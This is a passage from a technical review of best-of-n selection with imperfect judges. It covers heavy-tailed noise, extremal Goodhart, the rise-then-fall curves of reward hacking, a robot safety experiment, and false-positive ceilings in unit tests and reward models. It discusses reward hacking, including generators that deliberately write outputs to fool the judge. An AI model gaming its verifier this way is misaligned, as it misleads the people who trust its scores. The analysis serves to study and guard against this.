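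They also proved that if the tail of the noise falls faster than any exponential curve, as a normal distribution's does, selection can raise quality without limit, provided quality has no upper limit. Exponential noise is the boundary case. El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied it with quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and found that average quality rises and then levels off.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that even an apparently excellent judge can fail with power-law noise, a standard heavy-tailed kind. In one of their examples, where r is about 0.99999, average quality rose as selection became stricter, then fell sharply to where it would have been without selection. They suggest, as a rough rule, selecting a fraction no smaller than √(1/r² − 1). Even with r = 0.99, that means keeping at least the top 14%, or an n of at most about 7. This rule is a caution about power-law noise and does not limit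 every judge. They also found that if quality has a heavier tail than the noise, the judge becomes very reliable among the top scores, because an extreme score then usually comes from an exceptional candidate.

### Whether real judges have this kind of noise

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. Scores from both models for 30,000 strings of random tokens showed no clear heavy tail, although one outlier made Starling's results ambiguous. The researchers also searched for strings that Starling would score very highly. The best scored about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for the chat model's outputs, and the chat model would almost never have produced it.

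This is moderately good evidence that ordinary reward models don't have heavy-tailed noise. The experiment measured scores, not errors, but heavy-tailed errors would show up in the scores except in unusual cases. However, it covered only two models, both now old, and a sample of 16,000 is too small to show what happens once in a million draws.

Many other judges can't have heavy tails in the strict sense because their scores have a maximum. A test suite passes or fails a program, and a language model may grade on a scale from 1 to 20. Rare, large errors can still have the same effect. Suppose a judge is perfect except that a fault gives the top score to one candidate in a thousand, regardless of quality. With 100 candidates, there is a 10% chance that at least one benefits from the fault, and the average gain is about 2.3 standard deviations. With 1,000 candidates, the chance is 63% and the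 gain falls to about 1.2. With 5,000 candidates, the winner is almost certainly a random candidate that benefited from the fault. A small trial would probably not reveal the fault.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suspect that heavy-tailed errors arise when a system changes the environment in which people measure it. They simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how much users get hooked on what they have already seen. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with users' real satisfaction. The version with the highest measured score had a real satisfaction of 986, while the best version had 56,539. The simulation is very simple, and its error comes from one wrong assumption rather than chance, so it shows only that a high overall correlation does not guarantee that the top-scoring candidate is good.

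The guarantee for normal noise also depends on the noise being unrelated to quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the judge scores ordinary candidates, within one standard deviation of the average, with large normal errors, and scores all the others exactly. The errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet the highest scores almost all go to ordinary candidates with lucky errors, so the gain can't keep growing. (The paper gives the final gain as zero, but it should be one standard deviation, because the best of the ordinary candidates need the least luck.)

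*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines two cases in which errors and quality are related. If the two are jointly normal and quality varies more than the errors do, the gain still grows without limit. In the heavy-tailed case, low-quality candidates tend to have the largest errors, and strong selection drives the selected candidate's quality down to the minimum, well below a random candidate's.

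In experiments by Gao and colleagues, true quality first rose and then fell as selection became stronger. Independent normal noise can't produce such a fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the reward models' errors were related to quality, so that the outputs the models overrated most were also worse than average. But they can't rule out that these models had heavy-tailed errors.

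## How systematic error in the judge can reverse the gain

A judge with a systematic error overrates some feature of a candidate, such as its length. Suppose a judge prefers long essays, and longer essays do tend to be better, up to a point. The best-scoring of ten drafts will probably be a good essay, somewhat longer than average. The best-scoring of 10,000 will be one of the longest essays the generator writes, and probably too long.

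In an invented example, a generator writes essays that average 500 words, with a standard deviation of 100. The ideal length is 667 words, which earns 70 marks. An essay loses 3 marks if it is 100 words away from the ideal, 12 if it is 200 words away and 27 if it is 300 words away. The judge always picks the longest essay.

| n | Average length of the chosen essay | Average true marks |
|---|---|---|
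| 1 | 500 words | 59 |
| 2 | 556 words | 64 |
| 10 | 654 words | 69 |
| 100 | 751 words | 67 |
| 1,000 | 824 words | 62 |
| 10,000 | 885 words | 55 |

Only about one ordinary essay in twenty is longer than the ideal, so a longer essay is almost always better and this judge's accuracy r is 0.92. But the selected essay's mark peaks at 15 to 20 candidates, whereas every extra candidate would help if the judge's errors were random and normally distributed. The longest of 10,000 essays is worse than one picked at random.

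*Embedded Agency* calls this "extremal Goodhart", in which selection pushes the outcome outside the range where the measure and the goal are correlated. It compares the problem to extrapolation and says it is harder to anticipate than the effect of random error because the change can be sudden. A trial of the essay judge with up to ten candidates would have shown only improvement.

An overrated feature can also be useless without being harmful. Gao and colleagues give the example of informative answers, which tend to be both longer and better. Length then predicts quality without causing it, so a judge that rewards length will pick longer answers that are no better. They expected this to look much like random error in their experiments, shrinking the gain without making quality fall. El-Mhamdi and Hoang similarly distinguish a "weak" Goodhart's law, where pushing a measure too far is useless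 for the goal, from a "strong" one, where it harms the goal.

Gao and colleagues also left out a worse case, in which the generator deliberately writes whatever will fool the judge. They thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones.

### Correct and wrong answers compete for the top score

On right-or-wrong tasks, we can predict a reversal without knowing which feature the judge overrates. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between correct and wrong answers. If the generator is right 30% of the time, a sample of 100 contains about 30 correct answers and 70 wrong ones. The judge returns a correct answer only if the highest score among the 30 beats the highest score among the 70.

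Both of these top scores rise as n grows. If the scores in a group follow a normal distribution, the highest of n draws is roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the group's average. A higher average gives a group an advantage at small n, but the top score rises faster in a group with a wider spread. At large enough n, the group with the wider spread has the higher top score, even if its average is much lower.

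The start of the curve depends on something else. Going from one candidate to two raises accuracy only if a correct answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. With normal scores, that means correct answers must have the higher average. The two conditions together give four possible shapes:

| Group with the higher average score | Group with the wider spread | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
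| Correct answers | Correct answers | Rises towards 100% |
| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls towards 0% |
| Wrong answers | Correct answers | Falls, then rises towards 100% |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls towards 0% |

If the scores of correct and incorrect answers are equally spread, the selected answer will come from the group with the higher average as n grows. By the same reasoning, for most other smooth distributions, the selected answer at large n comes from the group that more often gets extremely high scores. Heavy-tailed scores therefore do no harm if the correct answers have the heavier tail.

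The second row of the table is reward hacking. Yano and colleagues estimate when it sets in by finding the n at which the two top scores meet:

average of correct + (spread of correct) × √(2 ln n) = average of wrong + (spread of wrong) × √(2 ln n)

Solving for n gives

n* = exp( (gap in averages)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²) )

Suppose correct answers score 1 point higher than wrong ones on average, with a spread of 1 for correct answers and 1.3 for wrong ones. The exponent is 1/(2 × 0.09) = 5.56, so n* is about 259. If the spread for wrong answers is 1.5, the exponent is 2 and n* is about 7. If it is 1.1, n* is about 5 × 10²¹, which is too many candidates for anyone to observe the reversal. Small changes in the spreads can change n* by many orders of magnitude, so n* is hard to estimate from data.

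The formula gives the point where wrong answers catch up, which is not the same as the best n. It also relies on √(2 ln n), which is too high for small samples, and ignores how many of the candidates are correct. Yano and colleagues call it a leading-order estimate, though in their simulations it agreed well with the best n. A direct calculation for the two examples, assuming that half the candidates are correct, gives these accuracies:

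| n | Spreads 1 and 1.3 | Spreads 1 and 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 61% | 61% |
| 5 | 69% | 65% |
| 10 | 71% | 64% |
| 100 | 68% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 58% | 21% |

With spreads of 1 and 1.5, accuracy peaks at about 5 candidates, close to the formula's n* of 7. With spreads of 1 and 1.3, accuracy peaks at roughly 15, but n* is 259, and by then accuracy has dropped to about 64%. Anyone who used n* as a target in that case would draw far too many candidates.

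### Whether real judges show this pattern

Yano and colleagues used six open reward models to score the 10,000 candidates per problem that Brown and colleagues had published. The data covered 2,878 combinations of problem and generator. Correct answers had the higher average score in 89% of cases. In 71% of cases, correct answers had the higher average and wrong answers had the wider spread, which is the condition for a rise followed by a fall.

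Actual reversals were less of a problem than one might expect from that 71%. With a small Skywork reward model as the judge, accuracy over all cases rose from 32.6% with 32 candidates to 37.3% with 8,192. In the subset of cases with reward hacking, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 16.3% at 256 candidates and then fell to 3.7% at 8,192. Accuracy was bound to fall in a subset defined by reward hacking, but gains in the other cases outweighed that fall.

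The average probably kept rising for two reasons. First, when the spreads differ only a little, the crossover lies far beyond 8,192 candidates. Second, the spread is an imperfect guide to the upper tail. On the GSM8K answers, all six reward models gave wrong answers a longer tail of scores at the bottom than at the top, so much of the extra spread came from wrong answers that scored too low to ever be selected. On the MATH answers by a Pythia model, four of the six gave wrong answers a longer tail at the top, so the risk depends on the generator and the task as well as on the judge.

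Cobbe and colleagues reported the best-known early case of a reversal in 2021, when they tested a 6-billion-parameter verifier on grade-school mathematics. Accuracy improved as the verifier chose from more solutions, up to 400 per problem, and then started to fall. They suggested that further search eventually turns up "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". They had trained the verifier on 100 solutions per problem, so it had probably seen few examples of mistakes that appear only once in several hundred attempts.

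Another of their results fits this explanation. A small verifier worked well with a much larger generator, so they suspected that verifiers often rely on fairly coarse cues instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly. A verifier that relies on such cues can separate most good solutions from most bad ones and still give a top score to an unusual bad one.

### How often the curve can turn

Khalaf and colleagues claim a more general result that covers graded quality as well as right-or-wrong answers. They rank all of the generator's outputs by the judge's score, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Selection multiplies an output's probability by a factor that depends only on n and the output's position in this ranking. The average true quality of the chosen candidate therefore depends only on n and how true quality varies along the ranking. Their theorem is that, as n grows, this average either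 moves in one direction throughout or reverses exactly once.

The theorem assumes that true quality is bounded and that no two outputs have the same score. It also requires that stronger selection always shifts probability smoothly towards higher-ranked outputs, as best-of-n selection does. It puts no other restriction on true quality, so it would apply to almost any judge.

As n grows, the true quality of the selected output can rise, fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, the same four shapes as in the contest between correct and wrong answers. Khalaf and colleagues call the fall followed by a rise "reward grokking". The shape depends on how true quality changes with the judge's score at the two ends of the ranking. Reward hacking, the rise followed by a fall, happens if true quality improves with the score among the judge's lowest-ranked outputs and worsens among its highest-ranked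 ones.

The name "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" overstates the theorem. One of the four shapes is steady improvement, so there is no turning point if outputs keep getting better all the way to the top of the judge's ranking. The simulated example of hacking uses 60,000 answers to one prompt, with the relation between score and quality deliberately reversed among the top-scoring answers. Quality rose and then fell, as that design guarantees. This shows that the effect is possible, but not how often real judges behave this way.

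The claim that the curve turns at most once is also too strong. The proof applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n. In one counterexample, candidates are correct if their quantile in the judge's ranking is between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.99, and wrong otherwise. The best of n is then correct with probability 0.9^n − 0.5^n + 1 − 0.99^n, which rises, falls and rises again as n grows.

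| n | 1 | 3 | 25 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the chosen candidate is correct | 41% | 63% | 29% | 99% |

As n grows, accuracy rises, falls and rises again. The few answers at the very top of the judge's ranking are correct, but with a modest n the sample rarely includes them, and the judge mostly picks the wrong answers ranked just below. The theorem holds if true quality changes direction at most once along the judge's ranking. This may be a reasonable assumption for many judges, but it needs checking, because someone who stopped increasing n at the first fall would miss the later rise.

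### A robot that chooses among 75 movements

Researchers rarely know exactly what is wrong with a judge, which makes it hard to study how its errors affect selection. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* by deliberately adding errors to the judge. Their generator was π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They tested it on LIBERO-Safety, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm has to move objects while following rules such as not touching obstacles or people's hands.

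At each decision, the generator proposed n short movements. The judge, a physics simulator, played out the next five control steps of each movement and scored the result, giving equal weight to safety and progress towards the goal. The robot then carried out the highest-scoring movement. Each attempt at a task lasted at most 200 control steps, or 40 decisions.

The robot's world was a simulation, so a judge that used the same simulator without changes predicted the next five steps perfectly. Khattar and colleagues compared this judge with three faulty ones. The first had random errors, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, in the predicted positions of objects. The second simulated an arm that responded too weakly to commands, and the third simulated one that responded too strongly. These errors affected the scoring but not the robot's movements.

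The experiment covered 60 task cases, run ten times each, with n from 1 to 75. Safe completion means the robot finished the task without breaking any rule. The first two rows below cover all 60 cases, and the others cover groups or single tasks that got worse.

| Tasks and judge | n | Safe completion | Attempts with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases, perfect verifier | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
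| All cases, average of faulty verifiers | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |
| Hardest human-safety tasks, arm too responsive | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Easiest obstacle tasks, arm too responsive | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% |
| Handing over a soda can, position errors | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
| Placing a banana, arm too weak | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |
| Placing a frying pan, position errors | 5 → 75 | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

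Across all 60 cases, the faulty judges did not reverse the gain. They kept about half of the improvement in safe completion but only about a fifth of the reduction in violations. The result for violations is more reliable. Each of the perfect verifier's figures is based on 600 attempts, so chance alone could easily move safe completion by a couple of points.

Position errors did the most damage. With 75 candidates, the judge with these errors gave its chosen movements an average score of 0.190, while the perfect simulator gave them 0.020. Safe completion was 44.5%, hardly better than with no selection. The frying-pan task is the clearest example of the judge's score rising while quality falls. As n went from 5 to 75, the judge's average score for the chosen movement rose from 0.119 to 0.196, while the movement's true average score fell from 0.004 to −0.001. Selection with a perfect verifier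 completed the task every time.

The evidence for reversals in particular groups is weaker. Khattar and colleagues picked these groups after seeing the results, and the single-task rows are based on ten attempts at each n, so in the soda-can result successes fell from five to one. Some reversals also didn't last. Safe completion on the obstacle tasks partly recovered at 75 candidates, and on the human-safety tasks with position errors it went from 56% to 48% and back to 56%.

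The human-safety result for the overly responsive arm was the most robust. With 18 attempts per case, safe completion still fell from 77% to 64% as the number of candidates rose from 30 to 75, while it stayed above 80% with the perfect verifier. However, the judge's average score also fell over that range, so quality did not simply fall as the score rose.

### Unsafe movements that look safe

A robot can choose an unsafe movement for two reasons. The judge may predict the violation but choose the movement anyway because it makes so much progress on the task. Even a perfect verifier can do this. Or the judge may fail to predict the violation. To isolate these missed violations, Khattar and colleagues discarded every candidate that the judge predicted to be unsafe and chose the best of the rest. They applied this rule to saved decisions from 40 of the task cases, using the judge with position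 errors.

The number of decisions with a missed violation rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Even 161 is only about 1% of decisions, but a robot makes many decisions in each attempt. With the other two faulty judges, the number rose from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42 as n grew. With more candidates, there are more chances that an unsafe movement scores well and the judge predicts it is safe. A filter based on the judge's own predictions can't remove these movements, because it relies on the same mistaken prediction.

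Part of the rise from 95 to 161 may come from a difference in which decisions were counted. With 5 candidates, the judge predicted that every candidate was unsafe in 268 decisions, and the researchers left those decisions out. With 75 candidates, at least one always looked safe to the judge, so every decision counted. The 268 were presumably among the most dangerous situations.

### Trusting the top score less

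Khattar and colleagues tried two ways to limit the damage with 75 candidates. One was soft selection, which picks a candidate at random but favours higher scores. A setting called β controls how strongly it favours them. At β = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and a very large β gives ordinary best-of-n selection.

| Faulty judge | Best β tried | Safe completion, ordinary → soft | Violations, ordinary → soft |
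|---|---|---|---|
| Arm too weak | 16 | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
| Arm too responsive | 8 | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |
| Position errors | 2 | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |

No single setting was best for every kind of error, and β = 0.5 lost most of the gain from selection. The figures also slightly overstate performance, because they show the best of four settings on the same tasks used to compare them.

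Soft selection with two of the faulty judges completed more tasks safely than ordinary selection with the perfect verifier (49.8%). Chance may explain some of this. Another likely reason is that the verifier perfectly predicts only the next five steps, so its score is still a rough guide to whether the robot will finish the task. Always choosing the top-scoring candidate may therefore over-optimize the score even without prediction errors.

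The other remedy was to change the weights on safety and progress. For each faulty judge, Khattar and colleagues chose the weights that gave the best true scores on a sample of saved decisions. The new weights removed the reversal on the hardest human-safety tasks with the overly responsive arm. As the number of candidates increased from 30 to 75, safe completion rose from 80% to 86%, whereas under ordinary selection it had fallen from 82% to 70%.

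The new weights, which came from only three task cases for each of the two arm errors, did not help in general. The other 57 cases were run with both the new and the original weights, using soft selection each time. The new weights raised safe completion slightly for the overly responsive arm, from 52.3% to 53.9%. For the weak arm, they lowered safe completion from 54.2% to 48.8% and raised violations from 3.2% to 5.1%.

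For the judge with position errors, the best weight on safety was zero, because its safety predictions were so unreliable that ignoring them gave better average scores. Safe completion rose by about two points, but violations also rose, from 8.5% to 9.2%, even though the researchers had fitted the weights on the test tasks.

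## Pass-or-fail checks and the ceiling set by false positives

With a judge that only accepts or rejects, the user either draws candidates until one passes or draws n and picks at random among those that pass. More draws raise the chance that at least one candidate passes, but not the chance that an accepted candidate is correct.

### The success formula

On a given problem, let p be the chance that a single candidate is correct. The judge accepts a share T of correct candidates (the true positive rate) and a share F of wrong ones (the false positive rate). One draw is both correct and accepted with probability a = T × p. The judge accepts it, rightly or wrongly, with probability

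s = T × p + F × (1 − p)

Suppose the user takes the first candidate that passes. The search ends successfully on draw k if the judge rejects the k − 1 candidates before it and then accepts a correct one, which has probability (1 − s)^(k − 1) × a. Adding this up over draws 1 to n gives

S_n = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n)

The first factor, a/s, is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. The second is the chance that at least one candidate passes, which approaches 1 as n grows. S_n can't exceed a/s, the precision ceiling.

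Iyengar proves that the formula also holds for a user who draws all n candidates and picks one at random from those that pass. If the candidates are in random order, the first one that passes is a random pick from all that pass, so taking the first pass and picking at random succeed equally often.

The table shows S_n for a judge that accepts 90% of correct candidates and 5% of wrong ones.

| Chance p that one candidate is correct | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 100 | Ceiling | Average draws until one passes |
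|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 51% | 63% | 67% | 67% | 7 |
| 0.01 | 0.9% | 7% | 11% | 15% | 15% | 17 |

On the hardest problem, about one in 100 candidates is correct. The judge accepts a candidate after 17 draws on average, and that candidate is usually wrong. With 100 candidates, this judge succeeds 15% of the time, compared with 63% for a perfect judge.

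The ceiling is easier to see in odds. Before the check, the odds that a candidate is correct are p to 1 − p. Passing the check multiplies them by T/F, which is 18 for this judge. At p = 0.1, odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 1, a 67% chance that the candidate is correct. At p = 0.01, odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, a 15% chance.

Since only the ratio T/F matters for the ceiling, reducing false positives is usually the way to raise it. If the judge accepted every correct candidate, the ceiling at p = 0.01 would rise only from 15% to 17%. If instead F fell from 5% to 0.5%, the ceiling would rise to 65%.

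False positives matter less when n is small. Iyengar shows that they lower the success rate by at most n × F compared with a judge that accepts the same correct candidates and no wrong ones. With F = 0.1% and ten candidates, the loss is at most one percentage point. A judge with a low ceiling can therefore look nearly perfect in a trial with few candidates.

He tested the formula by fitting it to a small pilot and forecasting success with up to 8,192 candidates. With a simulated judge, a pilot of 32 candidates per problem was enough to forecast success to within 1.9 points on average. A power law fitted to the same pilot missed by 7.6 points because it kept predicting growth after success had levelled off. With the public tests of CodeContests as the judge, the formula's advantage was only 0.6 points. Those tests accepted no wrong programs on most problems, so there was probably less of a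 plateau to predict.

*Test-Time Self-Play* gives a rough check on how the ceiling depends on F. In it, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) sampled programs from a small model, Qwen3-8B, for hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming benchmark. Four of their seven judges were artificial and rejected a set share of wrong programs (none, 25%, 50% or 75%). The other three were the benchmark's public tests, its private tests, and both together. Drawing more programs helped mainly when the judge was good at rejecting wrong ones, as the formula predicts. If p = 0.3 and the judge accepts every correct program, the ceilings for the four artificial judges are 30%, 36%, 46% and 63%.

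Raising p also raises the ceiling. Yoshiyama and colleagues had the model write easier practice problems related to the target problem, then trained it on them. This raised the share of correct programs by 35 percentage points without a judge, but it gained almost nothing on problems that the original model solved in at most 10% of attempts, where the ceiling is lowest.

### Thresholds and ROC curves

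Setting a threshold turns a judge that gives scores into a pass-or-fail judge. Raising the threshold lowers both T and F. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots T against F for every possible threshold. It runs from the origin, where the judge accepts nothing, to (1, 1), where it accepts everything. A judge that guesses at random has a ROC curve along the diagonal, because it accepts correct and wrong candidates at the same rate.

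Suppose that one candidate in ten is correct, and that scores are normally distributed around an average of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group.

| Threshold | T | F | Ceiling | Average draws until one passes | Ceiling if wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 50% | 16% | 2 | 16% |
| 1 | 50% | 16% | 26% | 5 | 20% |
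| 2 | 16% | 2.3% | 44% | 28 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 0.13% | 65% | 287 | 19% |
| 4 | 0.13% | 0.003% | 83% | about 6,100 | 13% |

When the scores of right and wrong answers are equally spread out, a stricter threshold always raises the ceiling but requires more draws. When the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, a strict threshold lowers the ceiling, just as a large n hurts best-of-n selection.

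The ROC curve shows why drawing until a candidate passes and taking the top score behave alike. At a given threshold, T/F is the slope of the straight line from the origin to that threshold's point on the curve. As the threshold rises, the point moves towards the origin, and the line's slope approaches the slope of the curve at the origin. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that this limiting slope determines the accuracy of both procedures with unlimited computation.

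Iyengar proves the same limit for best-of-n selection in a different way. Choosing the highest-scoring answer replaces a/s, the average precision above the threshold, with the precision at the very top of the score range. Either precision can be higher. With a threshold of 2 and the wider spread of scores for wrong answers, 22% of accepted answers are correct, but almost none of the highest-scoring answers are.

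The slope at the origin is hard to estimate from a small trial because few candidates score high enough. Dorner and colleagues conclude that results with little computation generally can't predict results with a lot. They also found that drawing candidates until one passes beats best-of-n selection for the same amount of computation, probably because it can stop early. They confirmed this advantage, and the limit the two methods share, with Llama and Qwen models on GSM8K and MATH-500.

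Iyengar's results on SWE-bench Verified look different at first because of how he compared the methods. A language model estimated the chance that each attempted bug fix was correct, and with two or more attempts, picking the fix with the highest score beat every fixed threshold he tried. But he gave every method the same number of attempts, so the threshold method couldn't save any by stopping early. It also picked at random among the fixes that passed, ignoring the differences between their scores.

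Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, summarize a judge by Youden's index, which is T − F. It is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. Their results imply that, for a user who draws until something passes, the gain in accuracy over a single random candidate is

p × (1 − p) × (T − F) / s

For the earlier judge at p = 0.1, this gain is 0.09 × 0.85/0.135, or 57 points, which raises accuracy from 10% to 67%. Youden's index alone is a poor guide to the ceiling, because the gain is also divided by s. A judge with T = 30% and F = 0.1% has an index of 0.30, compared with 0.85 for the earlier judge, but its ceiling at p = 0.01 is 75% instead of 15%. It needs about 250 draws per problem instead of 17.

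### Tests that let wrong programs through

Stroebl and colleagues measured this ceiling for real unit tests. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks with a few tests each, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, judged them with the original tests, and used the extended tests to determine which were correct.

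The lower a model's accuracy with a single attempt, the larger the share of its passing programs that failed the extended tests. The relationship was close to linear across several model families.

This limits how much a weak model can gain from more attempts. If only 80% of its passing programs are correct, it can't match a strong model that gets 85% of tasks right in one attempt, however large n is, because extra attempts only raise the chance that some program passes the tests. Several models in the experiment were in this position relative to a single answer from GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024.

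The result depends heavily on the tests. Most of the effect came from tasks where fewer than 90% of passing programs were correct (70 of 150 tasks on HumanEval+ and 128 of 321 on MBPP+). The estimates for the weakest models are also uncertain, because those models never produced a passing program on some tasks. Command Light had none on a substantial fraction of HumanEval tasks even after 1,000 attempts, so we don't know what share of its passing programs would be correct on those tasks.

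Stroebl and colleagues read ten of the programs that passed the original tests and failed the extended ones. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests didn't catch this because they contained only whole numbers. Another program failed on an empty list, and a third was too slow for large inputs. These are ordinary mistakes in cases the original tests didn't cover. Programs that passed only the original tests also followed instructions about naming, comments and line length less often than correct programs did.

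### Two shares with the same name

"False positive rate" can mean the share of wrong candidates that the judge accepts, which is F, or the share of accepted candidates that are wrong, which is 1 − a/s. The two can move in opposite directions. Stroebl and colleagues reported the share of accepted programs that were wrong, which was higher for weaker models. Iyengar reanalysed their data and found that F was higher for stronger models, rising from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The ranking of 17 models by F almost matched their ranking by accuracy.

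Both can be true because a strong model writes few wrong programs, and those few tend to be nearly right, which makes them much harder to catch. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time, the strong one is right 85% of the time, and every correct program passes. With Iyengar's values of F, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with about 5% of the strong model's.

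Iyengar describes his result as a replication, though he measured a different quantity from the one in the original experiment. Both quantities are useful. The share of accepted programs that are wrong indicates how far a user can trust an accepted answer. F measures how well the tests separate correct programs from wrong ones, and a rising F means that tests written for last year's model may be too weak for this year's.

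For judges that give scores, part of the rise in F comes from the threshold. Iyengar used 19 reward models to judge wrong answers that Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters gave to MATH-500 problems. With the same threshold for both generators, 16 of the 19 judges passed the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. He then set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. With these thresholds, only 9 of the 19 judges passed the larger model's wrong answers more often, about what chance would produce.

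The reward models therefore scored all of the larger model's answers higher, whether right or wrong. Anyone who changes the generator should reset the threshold, which requires a sample of answers already marked right or wrong. Ordinary unit tests have no threshold to adjust, so the only way to reduce false positives is to write better tests.

### More attempts, less trustworthy answers

Stroebl and colleagues found that the share of wrong answers among accepted ones rose with the number of attempts, even though each attempt at a given problem is equally likely to produce a false positive. This happens because problems differ in difficulty. Easy problems produce a passing answer within a few attempts, so answers accepted later come mostly from hard problems, where the ceiling is low.

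In an invented example, half of the problems have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.01, and the judge again has T = 90% and F = 5%. Of the answers that pass on the first attempt, 14% are wrong. Of those that pass only on the tenth, 81% are wrong, because by then almost every problem without a passing answer is a hard one.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this on mathematics problems in *Mining or Synthesis?*, a study of a training method in which a model learns from pairs of its own answers, one accepted by the judge and one rejected. They grouped problems by how many attempts it took to get both kinds of answer, after smaller samples had produced only rejections. Human experts and two language models then re-marked a random sample of the accepted answers.

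| Attempts needed | Wrong, according to human experts | Wrong, according to DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B | Wrong, according to Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 12% | 7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18% | 10% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24% | 13% |

According to the experts, about half of the accepted answers to the hardest group of problems were wrong. The language models found the same trend but only about a quarter to a half as many errors, so a team that used one of them to audit its judge would badly underestimate how often the judge accepts wrong answers.

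The researchers attribute the trend to the pass rate, p. If only one of n attempts at a problem is accepted, p must be low, so false positives make up a larger share of the accepted answers. If a judge accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, then 5% of accepted answers are wrong when half of all attempts pass, 16% when a quarter pass and 37% when an eighth pass. When only one attempt in 20 passes, all the accepted answers are wrong, because the judge would accept that many even if every attempt were wrong.

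The measured rise was gentler than this calculation predicted and started from a much higher level. The higher start may partly reflect answers that reach the right number by bad reasoning. The gentler slope probably has to do with the grouping, since a moderately easy problem will sometimes need five attempts through bad luck.

Training on such answers may teach the model to make the same mistakes. For Llama-3.1-8B, Rao and colleagues report an average score of 21.7 on five mathematics benchmarks when the training answers came from two attempts per problem. With 16 attempts, the score was 20.7, despite three times as many training pairs. The gap is only modestly larger than the variation they report between runs, but it suggests that the extra pairs were of little use.

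### When a wrong answer costs something

The success formula treats a wrong answer as no worse than no answer, but it is often worse, as when someone deploys a program with a hidden bug. Suppose that a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −c, and no answer is worth 0. An accepted answer is then worth having only if its chance of being correct is above c/(1 + c). This threshold is 50% when c = 1, 80% when c = 4 and 89% when c = 8.

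On a single problem, the expected reward is S_n minus c times the chance of submitting a wrong answer. Both terms grow in proportion to the chance that something passes, so every extra draw helps if the precision ceiling is above c/(1 + c), and the best n is zero if it is below. The best n is positive and finite only when someone must choose one n for a mixture of problems and can't tell which are hard.

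In the mixture of easy and hard problems above, the best n is 5 when c = 1, because by then most of the easy problems have passing answers. When c = 4, the best n is 2, and the average reward is negative from the fourth attempt on. When c = 8, making no attempts is best.

Stroebl and colleagues found much the same with real programs. They drew 200 programs for each HumanEval task and simulated stopping after each possible number of attempts, shuffling the order 1,000 times. They treated computation as free. With c = 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they highlight. When c was high enough, the best number was zero for some models.

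The Code Llama and Command models were exceptions. Their share of false positives rose only slowly with more attempts, while Llama-3.1-70B's rose steeply, so their best n was much higher, especially when c was low. The researchers couldn't explain the difference. They also had no evidence about the true cost of a wrong answer in any particular use, so the finding of "fewer than ten attempts" is specific to these models, tests and assumed costs. A user who can recognize hard problems could do better by abandoning them early and continuing to sample answers to the others.

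### Correct answers that fail the check

Wrongly rejecting a correct candidate usually just means drawing another. If T and F both halve, the ceiling stays the same and the search takes about twice as long. This assumes more draws are available. With a single attempt, S_1 = T × p, which is lower than p for any judge that rejects some correct answers.

In Iyengar's example from SWE-bench Verified, an agent fixed 32.5% of the bugs with one attempt. When a language model filtered out fixes with an estimated chance of being correct below 0.5, the success rate fell to 25.1%, because the filter rejected nearly a quarter of the correct fixes and there was no second attempt to replace them. The best policy was to use no filter with one attempt, a lenient one with two and a stricter one with four or more, so choosing the filter's strictness is part of planning the budget.

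More draws don't help if the judge rejects every correct answer to a problem. T is then zero on that problem, and so is the ceiling. If the judge still accepts some wrong answers, drawing more only makes it more likely that the user ends up with one. Stroebl and colleagues thought it unclear whether such problems arise in practice, but the tasks they had to exclude from their own experiment suggest that they do:

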